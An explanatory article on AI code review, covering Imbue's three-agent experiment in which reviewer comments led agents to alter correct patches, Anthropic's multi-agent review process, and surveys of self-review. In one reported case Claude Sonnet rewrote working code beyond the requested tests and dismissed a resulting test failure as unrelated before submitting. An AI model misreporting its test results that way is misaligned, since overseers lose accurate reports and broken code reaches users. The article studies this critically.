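Review comments on correct code can waste a developer's time, and they can do more harm if another agent acts on them automatically. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment with three agents. The first attempted a task from SWE-bench Pro, the second reviewed the patch, and the third edited the code in response to the review. None of them saw the hidden tests. The experiment used two reviewers, an open-source tool called Vet and the product announced in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026).

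In one task, Claude Opus correctly fixed the way the web browser qutebrowser reads colours. Vet flagged only the lack of new tests. Claude Sonnet added the tests, but it also rewrote the rounding in the working code. When Sonnet ran the tests, one failed because of the new rounding, but Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes and submitted the patch.

The score stayed the same in more than 70% of trials, and the average showed no statistically significant change. Imbue gives examples of both improvements and declines in the remaining trials but doesn't say how many there were of each. A patch to the automation tool Ansible passed 22 of 23 tests before the review and all 23 after it, whichever model or form of review Imbue used for the final step.

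Imbue also ran Vet on 15 tasks in which the first patch had already passed every test. Vet raised issues in eight. In six it suggested more tests, and in the other two it flagged a logic error or a possible edge case. After the agent's edits, one of the 15 patches no longer passed. Fifteen tasks are too few to estimate how often review breaks correct code.

Longer comments led Sonnet, the weaker model, to change more code. It changed 46 lines on average when it received the full reasoning behind each comment, compared with 19 when it received only a summary. Opus changed 11 lines with the full reasoning and 9 with the summary. In another Ansible task, Sonnet changed four lines when it worked from the summary, and the score stayed at 16 out of 17. With the full reasoning, it changed 113 lines in eight files, and the score fell to 8.

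Under the original prompt, the agent had to fix the issues in the review. Imbue tried several slightly different versions that let it skip an issue if it wasn't confident, and all of them stopped Sonnet's most damaging edits. A reviewer's false alarms therefore do less damage when the next agent can ignore them.

### Anthropic's account of its own reviews

Some companies already have agents deal with the issues that a reviewer finds. On the team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an agent has often dealt with these issues by the time the author returns, according to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026).

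Wang describes the rest of the team's process. Claude runs the tests before anyone opens a pull request, and a second agent reads the change without seeing the earlier conversation. Once the request is open, several agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team releases most changes gradually and can switch new features off quickly.

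Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team later had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more pull requests in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

These figures are good evidence that merging many more changes with less human review did not cause a surge in reverts. They can't show that the model reviewers caused the improvement. The models writing the code may have improved over the same months. Agents may also have split work into smaller changes, each less likely to need reverting. And a team that can turn off a faulty feature or fix it quickly has less need to revert, so the share of changes reverted can fall while the number of faults stays the same.

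To isolate the effect of review, the team could merge a random sample of low-risk changes after tests alone, then compare how many faults appeared in that group and in the low-risk changes that were also reviewed. It would need to count incidents and repairs as well as reverts, and follow every change for the same length of time. A small difference would suggest that the model reviewers add little to the tests on low-risk changes.

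More rounds of review don't always help either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds overnight. Each round can uncover a real bug, but the repair can add another, as Imbue's experiment showed. According to paddo, the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

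The team also tests its reviewer on past incidents, and keeps a new prompt, tool or model only if the score improves. These incidents work much like hidden tests, since the team knows what went wrong and the reviewer isn't told. But they include only faults that someone eventually noticed.

There is better comparative evidence on how review tools affect workload. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Tunc (2026) treated the arrival of GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025 as a natural experiment. At first, projects that adopted it received many more pull requests, and their maintainers had more to review. Later, pull requests from people moved through review faster, while those from bots took longer. Tunc measured speed and volume, so the study doesn't show whether the merged code had fewer bugs.

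### How often agents review their own code

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe in November 2026, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, paid for the survey (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The company benefits if businesses worry about self-review and buy a separate reviewer.

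Most of these organisations haven't entirely handed review over to agents. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. That review may be shallow, since 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes the tests.

About 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms, but not bugs the tool didn't flag. To find those, an organisation would have to record the faults that reach its users and check whether its reviewers had passed the code responsible. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks such faults at all.
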